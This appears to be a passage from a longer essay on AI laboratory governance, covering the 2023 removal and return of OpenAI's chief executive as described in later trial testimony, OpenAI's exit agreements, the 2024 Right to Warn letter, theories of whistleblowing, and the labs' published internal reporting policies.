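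McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents contributed to Altman's dismissal. Three involved the company's safety board, an internal committee that reviewed models before release. Altman had told the directors that this committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which they came to doubt. He had not told them that GPT-4 had been tested in India without the committee's review. He had also claimed that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. The other three incidents were his failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT, his delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board, and a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. According to Fortune (2026), Toner described the problem as a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

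Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had given Altman a written list of complaints in 2022, mostly about constant panic and changing priorities. A year later she passed screenshots to Sutskever, who compiled a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo to the directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

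Sutskever had checked very little of this. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job running the startup investor Y Combinator. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not ask that executive about it. He suggested colleagues for the board to interview, but he did not speak to several of the people he named and recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. He now calls the process rushed and blames the board's inexperience.

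The directors kept their inquiry small because they believed Altman would obstruct it if he found out, and he probably would have heard if they had questioned a dozen employees. As a result, they never tested their evidence. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett recommends would have given them another source. The directors also could not publish what they had without exposing the executives who had confided in them, so when the staff demanded reasons, they had few they were able or willing to give.

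### From Thursday's signatures to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him on Friday, shortly before announcing it in a blog post. Altman testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute it" and warned them that the post would cause chaos, according to Lopatto's trial notes (2026). The only reason the board gave in the post was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Brockman, whom the directors had also removed from the board, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

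Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting, but the board gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. When the executives told the directors that losing him would destroy OpenAI, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission, Toner replied in effect that it would be consistent with the mission. This was defensible as a statement of her legal duty, since a non-profit that exists to make AI safe could rightly close a company that was making AI dangerous. But she was speaking to people whose work and savings depended on OpenAI, and she had not told them what the danger was.

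Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the video site Twitch. It repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented it from supervising the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit at Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI.

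On Monday the employees sent the board a letter saying that the way it had removed Altman had "jeopardized all of this work", and demanding that he return and that every director resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. The usual count is 745 signatures from 770 employees, or 97%. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) gives a total of more than 750 within days. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions.

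The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and he was back in charge the next day. The share sale later went ahead.

### What the testimony corrected

Early accounts treated Altman and Brockman's move to Microsoft as settled. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote on the Monday that they "now work for Microsoft", but they never did. Altman was still trying to return to OpenAI, and in text messages to Murati he had called the alternative "plan b".

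The staff revolt was also less spontaneous than it looked, since executives plainly helped to organise the employees' letter. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one of them he asked her whether it was time to send the letter to the board. She doubted that it would matter, because she thought the directors did not care if everyone quit, but she was the first to sign it. On Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". None of this proves that the other signatures were insincere.

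Few signatories could have known that Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board were a significant factor in its decision, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team this. Murati would not stay as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she was herself determining the outcome.

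Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but could not plan it until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that he spent a long time collecting evidence. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Many people took his signature on the letter as an admission that the dismissal was wrong, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* shows him defending his part in it.

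Early reports said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to discuss merging the two companies. Sutskever, however, said that OpenAI's directors held a call that weekend with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. He said Anthropic was excited about taking over OpenAI's leadership but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter, but he didn't know which side had proposed it.

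### What remains disputed

Altman denied the central accusation, telling the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Murati's testimony partly supports each side. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that he was at times deceptive with her and told different people opposite things. But she called her concerns "completely management related", which is hard to reconcile with the popular belief that the dismissal was mainly about safety.

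The argument over GPT-4 Turbo involves two separate accusations. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, while McCauley complained that Altman had misreported the legal department's opinion. The Verge (2026) supports McCauley's accusation. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's senior lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. But she said that she then made sure the model went through the safety board. If she was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, as seems likely, Altman may have misled a colleague about a review that took place anyway. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

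McCauley also testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman had phoned employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This is hearsay, but if true, it would matter a good deal to how freely people signed. The trial settled none of these points. The jury's task was to advise on Musk's claims about the charity, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

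### How almost everyone came to sign

The 745 people who signed may not all have reached the same conclusion. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how people can act together without agreeing. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

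He imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

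If N(r) is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower, then N(r) people are willing to act once r people have acted. So the number who act grows while N(r) is greater than r and stops growing when the two are equal. In the original crowd, N(r) is r + 1 at every step, and everyone eventually acts. In the altered crowd, N(1) is 1, and only one person acts. The change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Two groups of employees with almost identical opinions could therefore produce a mass revolt in one company and a single resignation in another.

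Microsoft's offer lowered thresholds because it removed most of the risk in threatening to leave. Suppose a guaranteed job lowers the threshold of everyone in the crowd where the riot failed by one, except for the person already at 0. Two people now have a threshold of 1, so both join after the first person acts. Those three bring in two more, and eventually the whole crowd joins. At OpenAI, the guarantee probably lowered thresholds by much more than one. A researcher who would normally have threatened to resign only alongside hundreds of colleagues could sign early if the worst outcome was the same work for the same boss at a larger company.

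Visible signatures also help, because people can act on a threshold only if they know how many others have acted. An employee who would have waited for fifty ordinary signatures may need only Murati's, since the interim chief executive could be expected to know what was going on. During the weekend hundreds of staff had also posted hearts online in support of Altman, so many employees could see their colleagues' opinions before anyone sent the letter. Once 745 people had signed, only 25 had not, and their silence was visible too. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and such a fear would have lowered their thresholds further.

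Nobody has measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff. The signatures could have come from employees who were almost all devoted to Altman, or from a small committed group and several hundred others who saw no reason to hold out. Google's staff could not count on guaranteed jobs or the support of their own executives, and this may explain more of the difference between the two companies than the strength of anyone's convictions.

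### The case for the staff

A board without shareholders has almost nobody to correct it. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they take months to act, and OpenAI had only days. On this view, the employees acted as shareholders or voters do elsewhere when they remove people who have used power badly.

The directors gave the employees plenty of grounds to object. They had dismissed a chief executive on second-hand evidence, refused to explain themselves, appointed two interim replacements in three days and discussed handing the leadership to a competitor. The employees also had a point about the mission. A laboratory whose researchers have all gone to Microsoft does not make AI safer, and its non-profit loses whatever influence it had over their work. In March 2024 WilmerHale, a law firm the new board had hired, concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding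 gives the employees only limited support, because OpenAI released no written report and a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive even when it does not have to.

An employee who accepts this argument has a duty to look beyond her own job when the organization's leaders fail to do theirs. If she is asked to sign the letter, she should find out whether the directors have had a fair chance to explain themselves. If they have refused that chance, she may join her colleagues in forcing them out, and it might even be wrong to leave that to others who face the same risk.

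### The case for the board

The non-profit's control was supposed to keep financial interests out of decisions about safety, and the employees' financial interests were enormous. While Microsoft was discussing the mass hiring, OpenAI's chief operating officer calculated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. The lower figure is about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although the holdings were surely very unequal and the estimate may have included former staff. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity. Others may have been equally unconcerned, but a safeguard against financial interest does not work if the people it restrains can remove it whenever they believe their motives are sincere.

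The signatories also knew less than the directors. The board's silence was a reason to demand an explanation, but not evidence that no good explanation existed. The signatories went much further and insisted that every director resign, which ensured that future directors would know that dismissing a popular chief executive could lead to their own removal.

On this reading, an employee asked to sign the letter should first ask herself whether she would sign if she owned no shares. If she still doesn't know why the directors acted, she should ask for their reasons and an independent inquiry, and wait for the results before taking a position on who should sit on the board. That way she can fulfil the duty of upkeep without weakening the board, the only body in the company that can dismiss its chief executive.

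The testimony supports the staff's complaint about the process better than it supports their demand that the directors resign. The decision was rushed and needed a review, which the directors' departure did not provide. Still, nobody was circulating a more moderate letter on Monday morning, when Murati was worried about losing researchers to Google and Musk, and an employee who held out for one might have ended up with neither an inquiry nor a company. That excuses many signatories, but it excuses Murati less because, unlike Thompson, she could not plead ignorance. Whether or not she had wanted Altman dismissed, she could have told her colleagues what she had said to the board before she asked them to sign a letter against it.

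### The board afterwards

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo remained, joined by the economist Larry Summers and by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chairman. Altman agreed to stay off the board until the WilmerHale investigation ended, and rejoined it in March 2024 along with three new directors from business and philanthropy. McCauley had doubted Taylor's independence because Altman had proposed him for the board earlier and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned their connections. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's independence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

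In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. In April 2025 twelve former employees, among them Campbell and William Saunders, asked the court in Musk's case to hear their objections. They argued in their brief that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that he now believed the company had used its charter as "a facade to manipulate its workforce", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that it was only adopting the legal form that Anthropic already had.

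In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. The former employees had demanded this in their brief, but the attorneys general could block the conversion, so it is hard to say how much the brief added. When the restructuring went through that October, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of the commercial company in place of its claim to all returns above a threshold. Schizer testified that the non-profit had given up significant value without adequately assessing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion.

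The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent:

- The Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.
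- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.

The committee has more formal power than the directors had in 2023, when they could punish a chief executive for evading a safety review but had no comparable body to stop a release. The Foundation's independence is less certain. Taylor chairs both boards, as ABC7 News notes, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they hear from the same executives. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thinks the new members press harder for investors' returns. That is a columnist's judgement, but the attorneys general did protect the Foundation mainly against investors. If its directors dismissed a chief executive again, employees could still threaten to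 leave together, and they would own shares in a much more valuable company than in 2023.

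## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

OpenAI's employees could defeat the board in November 2023 because the company could hardly survive losing all of them at once. An employee who left alone had no such power, and most of her wealth might be in equity that she could sell only with OpenAI's help. The company used its control over that equity to make departing staff promise never to criticise it. Press reports forced it to back down in May 2024, and two weeks later a group of current and former employees asked all the leading laboratories for a right to warn the public.

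### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's staff often received most of their pay as equity, in units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people in the technology industry then regard it as theirs. But OpenAI's paperwork for new employees required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or the company would cancel their vested units, and few people gave this requirement much thought when they joined.

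The release included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade the departing employee from ever criticising the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed it on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Employers usually offer extra severance pay for such a promise, but OpenAI offered only the equity that the employee had already earned.

In two cases reviewed by Vox, which published Piper's reports, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign a long and complex set of documents. When they asked for more time to consult a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives reminded them that not signing could affect their equity. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and warned him that he would be unable to sell them.

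That threat was nearly as strong. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale organised by the company, and OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could take part. Someone excluded from every sale might hold equity worth millions of dollars and never be able to sell it, but OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing back.

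A company that controls the sale of its shares can limit former staff even without threatening them. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to lead research at the model-testing organisation METR, wrote that OpenAI had not allowed her to donate her equity or give it to a colleague. The rules later loosened for some, and Moneywise reports that employees who reached the $30 million limit in an October sale moved leftover shares into charitable funds. But in Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026), a former researcher still complains of being trapped with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued.

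Departing employees also had to keep the agreement itself secret, so outsiders could mistake their silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Some of them were by then testing models for safety or advising governments on AI policy. If one of them didn't criticise OpenAI's safety work, the public couldn't tell whether this reflected their professional judgement or a contract that barred criticism. The post suggested that former employees who were free to speak should say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

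The figure of 500 is a rough estimate from an incomplete list of former staff. Signing did not affect everyone equally. Barnes had assumed that the term did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said fear of financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. But she thought the agreement had probably had some effect, because she wanted laboratories to see her as someone who kept her word.

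### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, forecasting the progress of AI. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, he came to believe that advanced AI had a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more of its effort guarding against risks. He said Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

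Kokotajlo refused to sign the release because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, while TIME reports about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the right to give his opinion of the company, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still prevented him from revealing most of what he had learned there.

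Another participant asked whether Kokotajlo might have done more good by signing and giving the money away. The question was fair, because $1.7 million would pay several safety researchers for a year or more. Someone replied that people who sign such agreements should not lead work on AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of leading such work. Kokotajlo said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Refusing to sign may have cost him little or nothing, because OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, but he expected to lose his when he refused.

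### The company's retreat

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first report, saying he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before.

On 22 May Vox published documents with both men's signatures. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held the employees' equity. These contained the same rule and the power to exclude people from sales, and Gizmodo took his signature as a sign that he knew about the terms. The signature does not prove that he read them, but by Thompson's standard negligent ignorance is no excuse, and a chief executive should find out what he is signing before he signs away his employees' control of their savings.

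OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents. It also released former employees from existing terms, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee. One former employee realised that he was still forbidden to mention the agreement, so he had to ask permission before telling anyone that OpenAI had released him from it. Vox pointed out that the company had not promised to let critics take part in share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had always been eligible and that "we don't expect that to change".

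Even so, OpenAI abandoned a five-year-old practice within a week. Employees had an unusually strong common interest in this case because they would all leave one day and face the same documents, so they could be angry even if they disagreed about the dangers of AI.

In June whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A press release from the law firm KKC, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), alleges that the contracts stopped staff from raising concerns with federal regulators. On 1 July the whistleblowers sent a follow-up letter urging the SEC to enforce its rules against such contracts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC replied to the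 complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) also wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

No American agency had the job of deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release, but the SEC, a financial regulator, had rules about contracts that silence employees. The whistleblowers could therefore argue that the agreements were illegal even if the danger they concealed broke no law.

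### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

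The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have weak obligations to tell governments and have none to tell the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The letter asks the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
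2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns publicly, or with any of those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

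Each principle makes the company responsible for a problem that an employee would otherwise have to solve alone. Under the first, no company would make an employee choose between savings and the freedom to speak, as Kokotajlo had to. The second helps an employee who does not know whom to tell, or who fears that her manager will find out. An employee who is worried but not certain benefits most from the third, because she can raise a doubt without first proving a scandal. The fourth applies when an employee has tried everything else and can explain the danger only by revealing something confidential.

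Under the last principle, the signatories accept that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but say employees should stay free to go to the public if none does. A company that wants to keep its problems private therefore has to build a process that its critics would trust. The signatories do not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee will often disagree about that.

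### Confidentiality as a safety measure

Laboratories have good reasons for secrecy besides protecting their profits. Details of how a company trained a model could help a reckless competitor copy it, and a full record of a biological weapons test might teach someone to make the weapon. A published method for defeating a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. A researcher who leaks such material to warn people could cause the harm she wants to prevent.

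The risk grows with the number of people who can leak. Nick Bostrom and colleagues (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the member who most overestimates its benefits will tend to decide for everyone. Suppose a thousand employees hold a dangerous document, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

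The letter addresses this by excluding trade secrets from the third principle and asking employees not to release confidential information unnecessarily. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders describes a trade secret as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it. Confidential information is much broader, and includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. An employee can therefore reveal that a manager cancelled a test without helping anyone build a model.

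This works well for misconduct but less well for test results. Publishing a transcript of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen could be very dangerous, even if it would not help a competitor. The fourth principle also lacks the third's explicit exception for trade secrets. The independent organisation would offer better protection, because its specialists could read the transcript, check the employee's reasoning and warn the public without releasing the details. It would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, since one mistaken employee could no longer decide alone whether to publish.

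None of this justifies a ban on criticism, since a former employee can say that OpenAI's published safety plan is weak without revealing anything confidential. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, which had no safety purpose, but kept its confidentiality agreements, which stop more people from speaking. Barnes thought the confidentiality agreements were the bigger obstacle because they cover anything a person saw inside the company.

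She also liked a proposal for companies to mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause at a given level of capability, and let employees add anonymous caveats that everyone could read. An employee could warn the public that "we have not built the test for this" without disclosing anything about the model.

### What the laboratories have accepted

OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle before the letter appeared. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that no such term would prevent staff from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the term existed. Google DeepMind kept its lifelong ban until 2026, when it dropped the ban from new contracts only.

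The laboratories have accepted only part of the letter's second principle. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's 2024 policy included a way to report breaches of it anonymously. The companies later published fuller reporting policies, but an internal channel does not meet the letter's request for an anonymous route to regulators and an independent organisation.

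OpenAI responded to the third principle by saying that "rigorous debate is crucial", which does not give any employee permission to speak. Anthropic's promise is closer to what the signatories wanted, although confidentiality still limits what its staff can say. No leading laboratory appears to have accepted the fourth principle. It is the hardest to accept because a company would have to tolerate a breach of contract whenever an employee reasonably believed that the company's own procedures had failed.

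### When whistleblowing is permissible and when it is a duty

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known account of when an employee may or must go public. He developed it in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, and set it out in his textbook *Business Ethics*. He thinks that whistleblowing is permissible if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public, and the employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and exhausted the internal procedures without result. It becomes obligatory if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change at a risk worth taking.

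Kokotajlo went public in June 2024, when he signed the letter and described OpenAI's safety procedures to the New York Times. The harm he feared was serious, but De George's condition was that the company *will* do harm, and Kokotajlo could offer only a probability. His 70% was a personal forecast about advanced AI in general, and many informed people would have given a much lower figure. Yet the condition cannot reasonably require certainty. A one in a thousand chance of killing a million people means a thousand deaths on average, and few people would tell an engineer to keep quiet about a defect that was sure to kill a thousand.

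The condition therefore needs to cover serious risks, but it is hard to say how large a risk must be. If a small and speculative risk is enough, almost any laboratory employee would be permitted to go public about almost any model, but a warning may come too late if the employee has to wait until the danger is well established. Kokotajlo probably satisfies a sensible version of the condition, because AI companies acknowledge that their technology could be catastrophic.

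Kokotajlo clearly met the requirement to report the threat to a superior, since he took his worry to the chief executive. It is less clear that he exhausted the internal procedures, because nothing in his published account shows that he approached the board. By the time he resigned, however, the company had replaced most of the directors who had tried to remove Altman, and he could reasonably have expected little from their successors. If De George's rule does not require pointless steps, Kokotajlo was permitted to speak.

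He had much more trouble providing evidence. He told the New York Times about the unapproved tests in India that Tasha McCauley later described in her testimony, but he had heard about the missing approval from others. A Microsoft spokesman denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model, so an impartial reader could not have known whom to believe. On the day the letter was published, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details.

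The signatories could point out that the details were confidential. But confidentiality creates a problem for De George's account when it is applied to laboratories. On his account, a company that keeps its test results secret releases its employees from the duty to expose the company, because it makes convincing evidence harder for them to gather.

Kokotajlo also had little reason to expect success. He wanted OpenAI to stop racing towards artificial general intelligence, and a letter was unlikely to achieve that. De George's standard can apply even when the company has broken no law, so it suits AI better than the legal protections that the signatories found inadequate. But if the danger is legal, there may be no official with the power to stop it. By De George's standard, Kokotajlo was free to speak but had no duty to, and giving up most of his family's wealth to do so was more than morality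 required.

If the laboratories accepted all four principles, some whistleblowing that is now optional might become a duty. An employee who could safely give confidential documents to an independent expert would have a way to convince an impartial observer, at much less risk to herself.

### Complicity

Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George had misunderstood the source of the duty to blow the whistle. Whistleblowers often fail to prevent harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but he blew the whistle only when he testified to the commission investigating the explosion, after the seven astronauts had died. If the duty exists to prevent harm, it is hard to explain why Boisjoly had it.

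Davis replaced prevention with complicity, the moral responsibility that comes from taking part in a wrong. On his theory you must reveal what you know to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, when:

- you know it through your work for an organisation to which you belong voluntarily;
- you believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- you believe that your work will contribute to the wrong if you keep silent;
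- both beliefs are justified and true.

Under this theory, speaking out does not have to stop the wrong, and the speaker does not need documents that would convince a stranger. Whether Kokotajlo had a duty to speak depends instead on two questions that are not part of De George's conditions. The first is whether racing to build dangerous AI was a serious wrong or only a risky policy on which decent people disagree. The second is whether his forecasts contributed to it. The forecasts were not part of any product, but having people like him on the staff helped OpenAI look responsible. Todor Markov later made a similar complaint about the company's charter. If the race was a serious wrong and his forecasts contributed to it, Kokotajlo had a duty to speak however little it achieved, and signing the release would have been a promise to remain complicit.

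### A safety researcher and a product engineer

The two theories differ most over people with different jobs. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory's tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but the laboratory releases it anyway and says nothing about the tests. A safety researcher ran the tests, reported the results accurately and has a copy. A product engineer built the app that millions of people will use to access the model. He saw the results on a colleague's screen but has no copy, and nobody outside the laboratory would have much reason to believe him. Both have complained to everyone up to the board.

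In De George's view, the researcher has a duty to go public if doing so has a good chance of getting the model withdrawn. The engineer may go public but doesn't have to, because he has no convincing evidence.

Davis's theory nearly reverses De George's verdicts. The engineer's app spreads the dangerous model, and he knows from the results he saw that the release is wrong, so he must say so even if nobody listens. The researcher's work was an attempt to prevent the release and contributed nothing to it, so she has no duty based on complicity. She would acquire one if the company advertised that its safety team tested the model, because her work would then help to sell it. If the engineer had the copy instead of the researcher, De George's verdicts would be swapped, but Davis's would not change.

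It would be very strange if the researcher were morally free to keep quiet when she has proof of a grave danger and a realistic chance of stopping it. A defender of Davis can reply that the researcher has the same duty as any bystander to prevent a disaster when she can do so without sacrificing too much, and that complicity is only one source of duties. This seems right, and it means a laboratory's staff need both theories. De George better explains what testers owe, since they have the evidence, while Davis explains why the people who build and sell the product can't leave the matter to the testers.

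His theory is still very demanding for the engineer, who might lose his career to make an accusation that changes nothing. Resigning would not clearly release him, because the app would go on spreading the model after he left. If a thousand colleagues helped build it and know what he knows, each has the same duty to tell the public. They could fulfil it together, at much less risk to each, by signing one statement, but that statement would have to contain the facts. The Right to Warn letter contained almost none, because its signatories were still asking for permission to reveal them.

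## The laboratories' internal channels for raising concerns

The Right to Warn letter accepted that employees should use an adequate internal process before going public. OpenAI published its rules for internal reporting in October 2024, four months after the letter, and replaced them with a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its own policy in December 2025. Outsiders can now see how either company would handle a report, including where it might lead to no action.

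### What the companies have made public

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies raise concerns, started a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees and legal experts. The campaign asks each company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and then figures on how the policy works, such as how many people use it and how many suffer retaliation. Prospective employees could then compare companies.

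By December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had released fragments or nothing. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, says that one company sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

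OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) divided concerns into two kinds. Investigators handled alleged misconduct, meaning violations of the law or of company rules. Complaints about "business or policy decisions", which included product launches, went to the teams responsible for those decisions. So if an employee thought OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model without breaking any rule, her complaint would have gone to the people releasing it. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) added a category of "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith worry that a product could cause harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

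The best evidence for Google DeepMind and xAI is a questionnaire they completed for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Meta's answers do not appear there. The table shows what Google DeepMind and xAI said about themselves alongside the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | OpenAI, 2026 policy | Anthropic, breaches of its safety framework | Google DeepMind, own answers | xAI, own answers |
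|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and directors, apparently also research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers | No answer |
| Subjects | Misconduct, and any good-faith worry that a product could cause harm | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or of the safety framework, other safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading statements | Breaches of law |
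| Recipients | For misconduct: a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or a hotline. For safety: colleagues first, then Compliance or the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer | The board, an ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | A manager, legal or HR |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, on an outside company's platform | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but without specified technical protection |
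| Reports about an executive | OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and may notify the board's audit committee | At least one director receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Investigators can act without management's approval | Investigators can act without management's approval |
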